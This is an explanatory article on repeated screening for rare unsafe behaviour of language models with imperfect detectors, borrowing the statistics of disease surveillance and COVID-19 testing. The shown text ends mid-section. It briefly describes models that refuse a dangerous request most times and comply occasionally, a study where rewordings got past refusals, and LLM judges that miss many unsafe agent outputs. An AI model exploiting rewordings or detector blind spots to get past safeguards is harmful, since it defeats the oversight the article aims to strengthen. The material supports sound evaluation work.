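# Repeated Screening for Intermittent Unsafe AI Behaviour with Imperfect Detectors

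## What is being repeated, and how much would independent repeats gain?

Repeated screening means testing for a condition several times because any single test may miss it. Veterinary services use it to show that a herd or a whole country is free of an infection, and during the COVID-19 epidemic it became an argument for using cheap, moderately accurate tests. The same idea applies to language models, AI systems that write text and can also operate software as "agents". A model may behave badly only occasionally, for example by refusing a dangerous request ninety-nine times and then complying. A single test, scored by a checker that makes mistakes, is unlikely to catch this behaviour. How far repetition can make up for that depends a good deal on what the tester repeats.

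The variation arises because, at each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely option, and higher values give unlikely options a greater chance. Two answers to the same prompt can therefore diverge after a few words, and one can refuse while the other complies. Some variation remains even at temperature zero. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models and compared five answers per request at that setting. Llama 3.1 8B gave letter-for-letter identical answers to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. The answers probably varied because of tiny numerical differences in how graphics processors carry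 out the calculation.

Agents' results also vary because a tool may respond differently, or more slowly, the next time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on a set of software-repair tasks. The score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked. These tasks measured skill rather than safety, but chance affects safety tests in the same way.

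A *run* is one fresh output, or one complete agent task, that the model generates from a given prompt. (Developers often call this a "trial", as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* does.) The *unsafe rate*, p, is the probability that one run of that prompt produces unsafe behaviour. A *detector* labels each output safe or unsafe, and may be a trained classifier, a person, or a second language model acting as a judge. A *flag* is a label of unsafe. The detector's *sensitivity*, s, is the probability that it flags an unsafe output, and its *false-alarm rate*, f, is the probability that it flags a safe one. Medical writers usually report specificity, which is 1 − f.

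Estimating s and f requires comparing the detector's verdicts with human labels on a batch of outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They treat a "correct" response as the positive case, whereas here the positive case is a bad output. The judge in their illustration passes 30% of the bad responses and rejects 10% of the good ones, so in our terms s = 0.7 and f = 0.1. Deployed judges can do much worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a sensitivity of about 0.2, counted over defect patterns, for a judge that monitored agents handling customer transactions.

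A single test can miss an AI system's intermittent unsafe behaviour either because the run happens to be safe or because the run is unsafe and the detector fails to flag it.

### Four ways to repeat a test

The repeat that takes the least work is *regrading*, which means giving the same output to the detector again. A language-model judge usually samples its verdict at random, just as the model under test samples its answer, so the verdict can change. In Larsen's data, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, and the judge still labelled them inconsistently in 9 of those cases. For Llama, this happened in 1 of 643 cases. Regrading can catch an unsafe output that the detector missed by chance, but it doesn't help if the detector gets the output wrong every time or if the run was safe to begin with. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, concluded that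 "replication sharpens a biased estimate" after finding judges that agreed closely with themselves but were each biased in their own direction.

*Rerunning* the same prompt gives the model a new draw, so it is the kind of repeat that removes misses due to a lucky safe run. It also gives the detector a new text, in which the unsafe content may be easier to recognise. But if the prompt never triggers the behaviour (p = 0 for this wording), no number of reruns will reveal it, even if a different wording would trigger it.

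The reason for *changing the prompt* is that each prompt has its own unsafe rate, and small changes in wording can change it. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study, tested two GPT-4-series models with more than 3,200 reworded prompts. The models refused over 94% of the time, but about a third of the requests they refused in the original wording got through in at least one rewording. Every reworded prompt is also a fresh run, so some of those requests might also have got through on plain reruns. Separating the effect of rewording from that of rerunning takes several runs of each wording.

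The remaining possibility is *testing on another date*. A provider may update the model or the software around it, and an agent's surroundings change as well. Runs made on one afternoon all share that afternoon's conditions. Anthropic's guide recommends running a suite of established tests continuously to catch such drift. In animal health, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that the less often a herd is tested, the longer an infection can remain undetected.

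The kinds of repeat can be compared to blood tests on a farm. Regrading an output is like testing one blood sample twice, rerunning a prompt is like sampling another animal in the same herd, using a new prompt is like sampling a different herd, and testing at a later date is like coming back next month.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) formalises the point that each kind of repeat reduces only its own part of the error. It splits the variance of an evaluation score into parts due to the test items, the prompt wording, the judge, the temperature, plain replication and their interactions. Averaging over more judges reduces the judge part, but averaging over more replications does not. On 141 model responses to prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of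 the variance of the average score, and replicate noise for less than 0.5%. Using three prompt wordings and three judges, without any replication, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Increasing to five wordings and eight replications of everything raised the cost to 120 times that of the simplest design and cut the error by only a further 5%.

Messing wanted a precise average, and a rare event hardly changes an average. The calculation is different for someone who wants to catch the rare event at least once, so Messing's work is not a case against rerunning.

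### The chance of at least one true flag

The simplest scheme is to run one prompt n times and have the detector grade each output once. The quantity of interest is the *cumulative detection probability*, the chance that at least one of the n runs produces an unsafe output that the detector flags. Flags on safe outputs do not count towards this probability, but they also accumulate, and someone has to review them.

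Start with a single run. It yields a true flag if the output is unsafe, which has probability p, and if the detector then flags it, which has probability s. The chance of both is

p × s.

This does not require an independence assumption, because s is defined as conditional on the output being unsafe. However, s must be the sensitivity to the unsafe outputs that this particular prompt produces. A sensitivity measured on other outputs may be too high or too low.

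A single run yields no true flag with probability 1 − ps, either because the run is safe (probability 1 − p) or because it is unsafe and the detector misses it (probability p(1 − s)).

Now for n runs. If every run has the same chance 1 − ps of yielding nothing, and the runs have no bearing on one another, the chance that all of them yield nothing is the product

(1 − ps)^n,

and the chance of at least one true flag is

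1 − (1 − ps)^n.

The multiplication requires two kinds of independence. First, given the prompt and its unsafe rate, an unsafe result in one run must not change the probability of an unsafe result in the next. Second, the detector's errors must be *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know which outputs are truly unsafe, a miss on one of them does not change the probability of a miss on another. If p or s changes between runs, each run needs its own factor in the product.

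Conditional independence is easy to confuse with ordinary independence. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (Salinas and Stanford, 2024) illustrates the difference with Carol's dog, which barks 10% of the time when she is home and 60% of the time when she is out. Carol is more often home after six in the evening, so barking is correlated with the hour. But if you already know whether she is home, knowing the hour doesn't help you predict whether the dog is barking. Similarly, two verdicts may agree because both outputs are unsafe, and the formula allows for this. It assumes there is no further link between the verdicts, such as a blind spot for a particular phrasing that appears in both outputs.

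The formula comes from outside AI. Meletis and colleagues give it, in the same notation, as the standard expression for the probability that a surveillance programme finds at least one infected animal. There p is the "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection the programme is meant to detect. Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, applied it to a dangerous fox tapeworm that nobody had found in Sweden, Finland or mainland Norway. They set the design prevalence in foxes at 1%. In 2007 Norway tested 539 foxes with a method that, by their best estimate, detected about half of infected animals. With these figures, the formula gives a 93% chance of at least one detection if 1% of foxes had carried the parasite. AI developers use the same formula for "pass@k", the probability that a model solves a task at least once in k attempts,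 with success in place of unsafe behaviour and a perfect grader in place of an imperfect detector.

### One unsafe run in a hundred

Suppose a prompt leads to unsafe behaviour in 1% of runs (p = 0.01) and the detector catches 70% of unsafe outputs (s = 0.7). A single graded run then produces a true flag with probability 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007. Over 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one true flag is 1 − 0.993^100, or about 50%.

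To find how many runs a given level of assurance takes, set (1 − ps)^n equal to the risk of missing that one will accept and solve for n. For 95% assurance that risk is 0.05, and

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps),

which comes to 427 runs after rounding up. A perfect detector would need 299. When ps is small, ln(1 − ps) is very nearly −ps, so a handy approximation is n ≈ 3/(ps).

| Sensitivity (s) | True flag in one run | True flag within 100 runs | Runs for 95% |
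|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.7 | 0.7% | 50% | 427 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 18% | 1,497 |

Even a detector that misses four in five unsafe outputs has the same chance of catching one as a perfect detector if it is given five times as many runs. Whether that many runs is practical depends on the time and compute each one takes, which is very little for a short chat answer but much more for an agent task that lasts hours.

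Compare regrading. Run the prompt once and let the detector grade that one output m times, with independent errors. If the output is unsafe, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − s)^m. This is the "any positive" rule that Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give for several tests on one patient. But the output is unsafe only with probability p, so the whole expression is

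p × [1 − (1 − s)^m].

With the example's numbers, grading a single run once detects the behaviour with probability 0.70%, grading it twice gives 0.91%, and grading it three times gives 0.97%. Further gradings can't raise this above 1%, because in the other 99% of cases the behaviour is absent from the text. Grading two independent runs once each detects it with probability 1.4%, which is more than even a perfect detector could achieve on a single run.

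When the runs are fresh, a weak detector does little harm because a missed unsafe output only wastes a run, and the detector may catch a later one. The formula contains p and s only as a product, so halving the sensitivity has the same effect as halving the unsafe rate, which is to roughly double the number of runs needed. In 427 runs we expect about four unsafe outputs, and the detector needs to catch only one. The remaining 5% risk consists of the roughly 1.4% of such series in which no unsafe output occurs and the other 3.6% in which at least one occurs but the detector misses them all.

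That last figure is small only because the misses are independent. A sensitivity of 0.7 is an average: one detector might have a 70% chance of catching each unsafe output, independently of the others, while another might always recognise seven kinds of unsafe output out of ten and always miss the other three. Nobody could tell the two apart in a single run. Over 427 runs of a prompt whose unsafe answers are all of one kind, the first detector has a 95% chance of catching the behaviour at least once. The second will almost certainly catch it if it recognises that kind, and will never catch it otherwise.

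The runs themselves may also be linked. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats each run of an identical prompt as an independent trial, but calls this a practical approximation. Shared model state or temporary conditions on the provider's servers can make neighbouring outputs alike, and the error bars may then be too narrow. Böttcher and colleagues acknowledge that analysts of medical tests also commonly assume conditional independence, because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers do not usually report how far one test's result depends on another's. When Salinas and Stanford simulated correlated repeats of a diagnostic test, the gap between the independent prediction and the actual result widened with both the strength of the correlation and the number of repeats. The prediction of 427 runs is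 therefore least reliable for long series, where it would be most useful.

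## Why did frequent, less sensitive tests work against COVID-19?

In 2020 the standard test for the coronavirus was PCR, a laboratory method that copies the virus's genetic material until there is enough to measure. PCR can detect tiny amounts of virus, but results often took one or two days. Rapid antigen tests, which react to the virus's proteins, were cheaper and gave results within minutes, but they need much more virus in the sample, which limited their use. In *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening*, Larremore, Wilder and colleagues (2021) argued that screening and diagnosis need different tests. A doctor treating a sick patient wants the most accurate test available, but the aim of screening healthy-looking people is to find those who are infected before they infect many others, and the test can be repeated in a few days.

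Frequent COVID-19 testing is an obvious precedent for rerunning an AI model under a weak detector. How well the comparison holds depends on why the repeated tests worked, and chance contributed less than the formula 1 − (1 − ps)^n implies.

### Two tests and 10,000 simulated infections

Larremore and colleagues simulated the course of the virus in 10,000 infected people. Each person's viral load, measured in copies of viral RNA per millilitre of sample, reached 10^3 about three days after exposure, climbed within a few more days to a peak between 10^7 and 10^11, then declined more slowly. The two simulated tests differed in their limit of detection, the viral load above which a test turns positive. The limit was 10^3 for PCR and 10^5 for the rapid test, so the rapid test needed a hundred times as much virus to turn positive.

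The simulation counted people as infectious only when their viral load was above 10^6, because laboratories had found little or no live virus in samples below that level. It also assumed that 35% of people would isolate when they developed symptoms. The other 65% would isolate only after a positive test.

Weekly testing removed 62–66% of total infectiousness, and fortnightly testing removed 45–47%. These figures probably include the effect of people isolating because of symptoms. The testing interval had a much larger effect than the choice of test, which made little difference.

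In the simulation, both tests have limits of detection below 10^6, the viral load at which people become infectious, so either test catches any infectious person who takes it. PCR turns positive earlier, but with the paper's settings, the viral load takes only about two-thirds of a day on average to climb from PCR's limit of 10^3 to the other test's limit of 10^5. A weekly test will rarely fall in that gap. PCR also stays positive for longer during recovery, but by then isolating the person prevents almost no transmission.

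In the basic simulation, a "less sensitive" test is therefore one that needs more virus to give a positive result. It always detects virus above its limit and never below it, whereas an AI detector with independent errors misses at random. A second test helps because the amount of virus has grown in the meantime.

Two models of whole populations supported the result. One had 20,000 people who all mixed with one another, as on a large campus, with about one infection a day arriving from outside. The other represented the 8.4 million people of New York City, with their households and age groups. In example runs of the campus model without testing, the number of people infected at one time reached the thousands. Weekly testing with either test kept that number in the hundreds, and using the rapid test every three days kept it to a few dozen at most. Testing every two weeks did not control infections.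 The findings also held when Larremore and colleagues changed the assumed link between viral load and infectiousness.

### The chance that a test falls in the window

A simpler calculation shows how much of this comes from the schedule alone. The *detection window* is the period during which a condition is present strongly enough for the test to find it. Suppose the window lasts w days, a person takes a test every D days, and the infection begins at a random point in that schedule. Write

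w = kD + r,

where k is the number of whole testing intervals that fit into the window and r is the number of days left over. At least k tests always fall inside the window, and one more does so with probability r/D. If each test inside the window has an independent chance s of detecting the infection, all of them miss with probability (1 − s)^k when there are k tests and (1 − s)^(k+1) when there are k + 1. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the chance of detection:

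1 − [(1 − r/D)(1 − s)^k + (r/D)(1 − s)^(k+1)].

If the window is five days and tests are three days apart, one interval fits with two days left over, so k = 1 and r = 2. One test always falls in the window, and a second falls in it two times out of three. With s = 0.8, the chance of missing the infection is (1/3 × 0.2) + (2/3 × 0.04), or about 9%, so the schedule detects about 91% of infections.

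| Interval between tests | s = 1.0 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 3 days | 100% | 91% | 67% |
| 7 days | 71% | 57% | 36% |
| 14 days | 36% | 29% | 18% |

A perfect weekly test detects only 71% of infections, because two windows in seven open and close between tests. A test with 80% sensitivity detects more infections when used every three days, but this requires a little over twice as many tests. A test with 50% sensitivity used every three days detects slightly fewer than the perfect weekly test, so testing this often doesn't fully make up for sensitivity that low.

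When the interval is longer than the window, the formula reduces to s × w/D. Sensitivity and frequency then trade off one for one, as p and s do in repeated AI runs, so a 50% test every week detects as many infections as a perfect test every fortnight. Sensitivity can't rise above 1, but a tester can keep shortening the interval for as long as the budget allows.

The formula also counts a detection on the last day of the window as fully as one on the first, although isolation achieves very little by then. If infectiousness were constant over the five days, a perfect weekly test with instant results would catch 71% of infected people, on average halfway through the window, and so would remove about 36% of the infectiousness. *Modeling the transmission mitigation impact of testing for infectious diseases* (Middleton and Larremore, 2024) therefore defines "testing effectiveness" as the fraction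 by which testing and isolation reduce transmission, rather than the fraction of cases found. For an AI developer testing a model before release, a late detection is worth nearly as much as an early one, so the probability of detection is closer to what matters.

In a separate model, described in *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies*, Paltiel, Zheng and Walensky (2020) simulated an 80-day semester at a college with 5,000 students, ten of them infected at the start. With a test of 70% sensitivity, daily screening led to 162 infections, screening every three days to 379, and weekly screening to 1,840. Raising the sensitivity to 90% prevented only 13 infections under daily screening but 722 under weekly screening. Sensitivity therefore matters a good deal when testing is weekly, but is secondary when testing is already frequent. Even so, the more sensitive test used weekly allowed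 about three times as many infections as the less sensitive one used every three days.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. The test in the campus model had a false-alarm rate of 2%, so each round of screening 5,000 mostly healthy students would wrongly flag about 100 of them. The disruption from a false alarm depends on the setting. Wells, Pandey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Comparative analyses of eighteen rapid antigen tests and RT-PCR for COVID-19 quarantine* that a false alarm on an offshore oil platform may mean evacuating a healthy worker by helicopter. They still considered this less disruptive than missing a case and having an outbreak.

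### What a late result costs

A positive test can reduce transmission only once the person learns the result and isolates. Larremore and colleagues simulated a person who was tested six days after exposure, two days after their viral load peaked. If the result is immediate, isolation removes 65% of that person's total infectiousness. If the result takes two days, 34% of the total comes during the wait and isolation removes only 31%. They concluded that even a one-day delay compromises a screening programme. In their population models, testing every day or every three days only partly limited total infections when results were delayed.

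The window formula gives a rough estimate of how much each day of delay reduces timely detection. If a result takes T days, the person can isolate within the window only if they were tested at least T days before it closed, so the usable window shrinks from w to w − T. For a perfect weekly test and a five-day window, a one-day delay cuts the chance of timely detection from 71% to 57%, the same as for an instant test with s = 0.8 on the same schedule. A two-day delay cuts the chance to 43%.

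Wells and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with data on 18 antigen tests. For repeated screening, the antigen tests outperformed PCR when PCR results took 24 hours. Their model was also consistent with records from an offshore oil site, where a medic gave workers three rapid tests during their first nine days on board.

Testing more often can delay results when a laboratory has to process the samples. *SARS-CoV-2 screening* (2021) modelled testing with turnaround times from a laboratory in Cambridge, England. Shortening the interval between tests helped until, at five days, demand exceeded the laboratory's capacity and a backlog formed. Keeping demand slightly below capacity prevented more transmission than exceeding it. *An epidemiological modeling framework to inform institutional-level response to infectious disease outbreaks* (2023) describes the same problem at universities when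 the more transmissible Omicron variant arrived. Weekly testing had become less effective, but many universities could not have obtained enough kits, equipment and staff within a month to test more often without delaying results.

### Bad swabs and people who never take the test

Larremore and colleagues also simulated an epidemic that was already under way. Testing began when 4% of the population was infected and each infected person would otherwise infect 1.5 others. The programme used the rapid test with immediate results. This time they assumed that bad swabbing turned 10% of would-be positive results negative, and that only 50% or 75% of people took part.

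With 75% of people testing every three days, the epidemic was heading for extinction within six weeks, and total infections fell by 88%. With 50% testing weekly, infections fell by only 42% to 46%, depending on the population model. The two intermediate schemes, 50% testing every three days and 75% testing weekly, reduced infections by 62% to 73%.

A bad swab and a refusal both make a single round of testing miss an infected person, but they have very different effects over several rounds. According to the supplement to the 2020 preprint *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 surveillance*, the simulation discards a fixed share of positive results "uniformly at random", so someone whose swab failed on Monday has the same chance as anyone else of a good swab on Thursday. In the same simulation, a person who refuses does so in every round.

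Suppose people take a daily test with s = 0.8 and the window lasts five days. If 10% of swabs are bad, the sensitivity drops to 0.72, but five tests in a row still detect 99.8% of infections. If instead 10% of people never take the test, the programme can't detect more than 90% of infections, however often everyone else tests.

The supplement combines the two failures in a formula for R, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Let R0 be its value without testing, φ the share of people who take part, f_0 the share of infectiousness that self-isolation removes without any testing, and f_test the share removed among people who take part, including by self-isolation. Swab quality enters through f_test. Larremore and colleagues describe R as a weighted combination of participants and non-participants, which amounts to

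R ≈ R0 × [φ(1 − f_test) + (1 − φ)(1 − f_0)] / (1 − f_0).

If a fraction φ of the population took part and testing removed all their infectiousness, R would fall only from R0 to R0 × (1 − φ). With R0 = 2.5 and half the population taking part, R would be 1.25, so the epidemic would keep growing even with a perfect test given continuously. With R0 = 1.5, as in the simulated outbreak, R would be 0.75 and the epidemic would shrink.

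The formula assumes that participation, viral load and swab quality are independent. Larremore and colleagues acknowledge that real-life refusals cluster by social group and place, which could be a serious obstacle. Some people probably also swab badly every time. Repeated tests would miss their infections, as they miss those of people who refuse testing, so more frequent testing would help less than the simulation predicts.

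Participation was a severe problem in practice. In August 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration told people with symptoms to repeat a negative antigen test after 48 hours, and people without symptoms to repeat it twice. *Characteristics Influencing Adherence to SARS-CoV-2 Serial Antigen Testing* (McGarity, Pollack and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of almost 2.2 million people who had tested negative at pharmacies and other community sites. 98.2% had no second test on record, and fewer than 1% took one as instructed. The records exclude home tests, so the true rate of retesting must have been higher, perhaps much higher.

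Among people with symptoms who returned, 24.9% tested positive the second time. This does not mean that the first test missed a quarter of infections, or that a quarter of everyone who tested negative was infected. People who felt worse or had been near someone with COVID-19 had more reason to return, and recent contact with an infected person was associated with higher odds of following the schedule.

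Prisons can organise testing far more tightly than pharmacies can. *Mass SARS-CoV-2 Testing in 16 State Correctional Facilities During the Pandemic* (Kim, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 600,000 tests from Connecticut's prisons and jails between 2020 and 2023. Regular mass screening found 47.2% of the positive results, contact tracing 32.4%, and screening for symptoms only 1.3%. For each person who tested positive in mass screening, isolation prevented an estimated 877 exposure-days. An exposure-day is a day on which another resident who could catch the virus would have shared a cell or cellblock with that person.

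This is good evidence that screening finds people whom symptom checks overlook. It is weaker evidence about how many infections screening prevented, because the study had no unscreened prisons for comparison and exposure-days don't directly measure infections. The study also doesn't test the case for cheap antigen tests, because the mass-screening samples in the analysis of delays were tested by PCR. During the winter of 2021/22, recorded infections in the prisons were 17 to 29 percentage points below two estimates for the surrounding community. Crowded housing should have pushed them above those estimates, so Kim and colleagues suspect that the programme missed infections.

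### Growth or mere repetition?

The Test Us At Home study tested the same people repeatedly, so its data can show how much repetition helps. More than 7,000 people across the United States took a rapid antigen test and a PCR test every 48 hours for about two weeks. *Performance of Rapid Antigen Tests to Detect Symptomatic and Asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (Soni, Herbert, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 154 participants who became infected during the study, and measured how many PCR-confirmed infections the antigen tests found after one, two and three attempts.

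If each repeat test were independent and had the same sensitivity s as the first, two tests would detect a fraction 1 − (1 − s)^2 of infections and three would detect 1 − (1 − s)^3. The table compares these predictions with the observed results. "First week" pools people who started testing at different points in the week after their first positive PCR test.

| Group and starting day | One test | Two tests: predicted | Two tests: observed | Three tests: predicted | Three tests: observed |
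|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms, first PCR-positive day | 11.7% | 22% | 50.7% | 31% | 74.6% |
| No symptoms, first week | 38.8% | 63% | 62.7% | 77% | 79.0% |
| Symptoms, first week | 82.5% | 97% | 93.4% | 99.5% | 94.3% |

Among people without symptoms who started testing on the first day, three tests detected 63 percentage points more infections than one. Repeating a test of constant sensitivity would account for about 20 of those points. Most of the rest probably came from the growth of the virus. On the first day, more than three-quarters of people without symptoms had so little virus that PCR needed at least 30 rounds of copying to find it, and six days later most had more virus than that. Some will also have developed symptoms by their second or third test. The exact split is uncertain because the group had fewer than 100 people, but the gap between the 31% expected from repetition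 alone and the 75% observed is much too large to be due to chance.

In the second row, the predictions that assume independence are within two points of the results, but this is probably a coincidence. The row mixes people whose viral load was still rising, for whom later tests were more sensitive, with people whose infections the test tended to miss each time. These two effects seem to cancel out.

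Among people with symptoms, whose viral loads were already high, the third test raised detection by less than one percentage point. If each test had missed infections independently, about 0.5% of infections would have gone undetected after three tests, but 5.7% did. Either the tests repeatedly missed the same infections, or viral loads fell before the later tests.

The figures for people without symptoms leave out 20 participants who had one positive PCR test between two negative ones. None of them tested positive on an antigen test. They may have had very brief infections, or their positive PCR results may have been wrong. Including them lowers the first-week figures for people without symptoms to 34%, 55% and 69%.

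Rerunning a prompt on an unchanged AI model has no equivalent to the virus's growth between tests. Unless the model's behaviour changes over time, the tester benefits only from repetition, and the COVID-19 results in the first row overstate that benefit.

In *SARS-CoV-2 Viral Shedding and Rapid Antigen Test Performance*, Smith-Jeffcoat, Mellis and colleagues (2024) tested people even more often. Participants from households in which someone had COVID-19 took an antigen test and a PCR test every day for ten days. On days when PCR was positive, the antigen test was positive 47% of the time. At that rate, if misses were independent, a person with five PCR-positive days would have a 96% chance of at least one positive antigen test, but only 164 of the 236 infected people (69%) ever had one.

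This weakens the case for frequent screening less than it may seem, because screening aims to find infectious people. Only 61% of participants ever had a sample from which a laboratory could grow live virus, and on days when it could, the antigen test was positive 80% of the time. Many of the infections that the test kept missing may never have posed much risk to others. But the test did worst on days without symptoms, when people have the least reason to isolate without a test. It caught only 45% of the samples containing live virus on those days, against 94% on days with fever. In the simulation by Larremore and colleagues, the rapid test finds every infectious person who takes it, with or without symptoms. In these households, 72 infected people tested negative every time.

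## What happens to the gain when the same cases are missed again?

A test that has missed a case once is often more likely than usual to miss it again. For example, the 72 infected people whose antigen tests never turned positive were missed even with daily testing. For two tests, the correlation between the results is the only extra number needed to calculate how much this reduces the gain from repetition. The correlation is not enough for a longer series, because two detectors that perform the same over two tests can differ a good deal over ten.

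### Two tests

Take a set of cases that all have the condition. In AI screening, a case could be one unsafe output that the detector grades several times, or a prompt whose unsafe answers all resemble one another. Each test has an average sensitivity s and so misses a share 1 − s of the cases. If the misses were independent, both tests would miss a share (1 − s)². If they tend to fall on the same cases, the share is larger by the covariance of the two results, which equals their correlation ρ times s(1 − s):

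P(both miss) = (1 − s)² + ρs(1 − s).

Here ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how alike repeated results on the same case are. It is 0 if the results are independent given the true state and 1 if they always agree. With s = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, the probability of two misses is 0.09 + 0.147 = 0.237. Two tests therefore catch 76% of cases, compared with 91% if they were independent.

The right-hand side also equals (1 − s) × [1 − s(1 − ρ)], so the second test catches a fraction s(1 − ρ) of the cases that the first one missed. In the example, it catches 21% of those cases, compared with 70% of cases in general.

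*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) applies the same calculation to a test with 90% sensitivity. Two independent tests catch 99.0% of cases. With a correlation of 0.25 they catch 96.8%, and with 0.5 they catch 94.5%. With 0.75 they catch 92.2%, so the second test finds less than a quarter of the cases the first one missed.

When the two tests are of different kinds, their sensitivities limit how strongly the results can be correlated. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, combined a COVID-19 antigen test of 70% sensitivity with a PCR test of 90% sensitivity and calculated that the pair would catch 97% of infections if the tests were independent. According to *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, the covariance can't exceed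 the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two, which here is 0.70 − 0.63 = 0.07. At that limit, the antigen test detects no infections that PCR misses, so the pair catches 90%, the same as PCR alone. If we know only the two sensitivities and that the correlation isn't negative, the pair could catch anywhere from 90% to 97% of infections.

Negative correlation between the two tests' misses would help. In the extreme case that Fanshawe and colleagues describe, the tests always disagree, so each catches every case the other misses. Repeats of the same test are unlikely to behave like this, because whatever makes a case hard to detect the first time will usually make it hard to detect the second time.

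### Two models that agree on two tests and disagree on ten

Going beyond two tests requires an assumption about how sensitivity varies from case to case. Suppose each case has its own sensitivity, and repeated tests of a case are independent given that sensitivity. Then ρ measures how much the cases differ. It equals the variance of their sensitivities divided by s(1 − s), the largest variance possible when the average is s. The two models below both have s = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7.

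In the first model, the sensitivities follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with a shape set by two parameters, a and b. The average is a/(a + b) and the intraclass correlation is 1/(a + b + 1), so a = 0.3 and b = 0.1286 give the required values. The curve is U-shaped, so the detector catches most cases either nearly every time or hardly ever. Some cases fall at every level in between, but none is completely undetectable.

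Each miss is evidence that the case is a hard one. After i misses, the distribution of the case's sensitivity is again a beta distribution, now with parameters a and b + i, so the next test misses with probability (b + i)/(a + b + i). The probability of n misses in a row is the product of these terms for i = 0 to n − 1:

P(n misses) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

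The first term is 0.3, the second 0.79, the third 0.88 and the tenth 0.97. So the first test catches 70% of all cases, the second catches 21% of those the first missed, and the tenth catches only 3% of those that all nine earlier tests missed.

In the second model, 23% of cases are *systematic misses*, which the detector fails to flag however often it tests them. It catches each of the others with probability 0.91 per test. (In general, the detectable cases have sensitivity s + ρ(1 − s), and their share of all cases is s divided by that number.) The share that n tests catch is

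0.77 × (1 − 0.09^n).

| Number of tests | Independent misses | Beta model | Systematic-miss model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 97% | 79% | 77% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 86% | 77% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 93% | 77% |

If misses were independent, three tests would be enough to catch 95% of cases. Under the beta model it would take about 320 tests, and under the systematic-miss model no number of tests would be enough.

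For large n, the share of cases that the beta model still misses is close to 0.28 × n^(−0.3), a power law that falls much more slowly than the exponential 0.3^n of independent tests. Doubling the number of tests removes only about a fifth of the remaining misses, and halving them takes ten times as many tests. The cases left after n tests are mostly those with a sensitivity of around 1/n or less, and the beta curve always includes some of these. In the systematic-miss model, by contrast, two tests find nearly every case that the detector can find, so further tests add almost nothing.

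Other models with the same s and ρ also give different results. In their simulations of repeated diagnostic tests, Salinas and Stanford created correlation by giving each test a fixed probability of copying a random draw shared by the whole series. With s = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, sensitivity is effectively 11% for 30% of cases and 95% for the rest, so ten tests would catch 91% of cases. Every case in this model has some chance of being caught on each test, so a long enough series catches nearly all of them.

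Telling the models apart takes at least three tests per case. Together, s and ρ fix the mean and variance of the case sensitivities, which determine the probability of two misses. The probability of three misses also depends on the distribution's skewness. Among cases that two tests have missed, a third test catches 12% in the beta model and 2% in the systematic-miss model. To detect that difference, a tester needs many cases that two tests have missed and a better method has confirmed as positive.

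For a prompt that leads to unsafe behaviour in 1% of runs, 427 runs gave a 95% chance of at least one true flag when misses were independent and s = 0.7. That chance falls if the detector's sensitivity differs between prompts, as in these models, but is the same for all unsafe answers to one prompt. For a prompt picked at random, it is then about 79% in the beta model and 75% in the systematic-miss model, where no number of runs can raise it above 77%. If prompts also differ in their unsafe rates, the chance is lower still for the same average rate. The correlation of 0.7 is only an illustration, and the value for a real detector, such as a language-model judge, has to be measured.

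### The effective number of repeats

Statisticians often express correlation as an *effective number of repeats*, meaning the number of independent results that would estimate an average as precisely as n correlated ones. The variance of an average of n independent results is s(1 − s)/n. When the results are correlated, every pair of them adds some covariance, and the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is therefore

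n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.7, ten repeats give as much information as 1.37 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/ρ, or 1.43. Grading two unsafe outputs once each therefore gives more information about a detector's average sensitivity than grading one unsafe output ten times.

Substituting the effective number for n in the detection formula gives the wrong answer. For ten tests, the result is 1 − 0.3^1.37, or 81%, whereas the beta model gives 86% and the systematic-miss model 77%. The substitution also limits detection to 82% of cases, however many tests are run. The beta model has no such limit, and the systematic-miss model has a lower one.

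The shortcut fails because the precision of an average depends only on how pairs of results vary together, while a series misses a case only if all n results are misses. In this example the error is small with two tests (75.7% instead of 76.3%), so checking the shortcut on two tests could make it look sound.

### What a second stool sample finds

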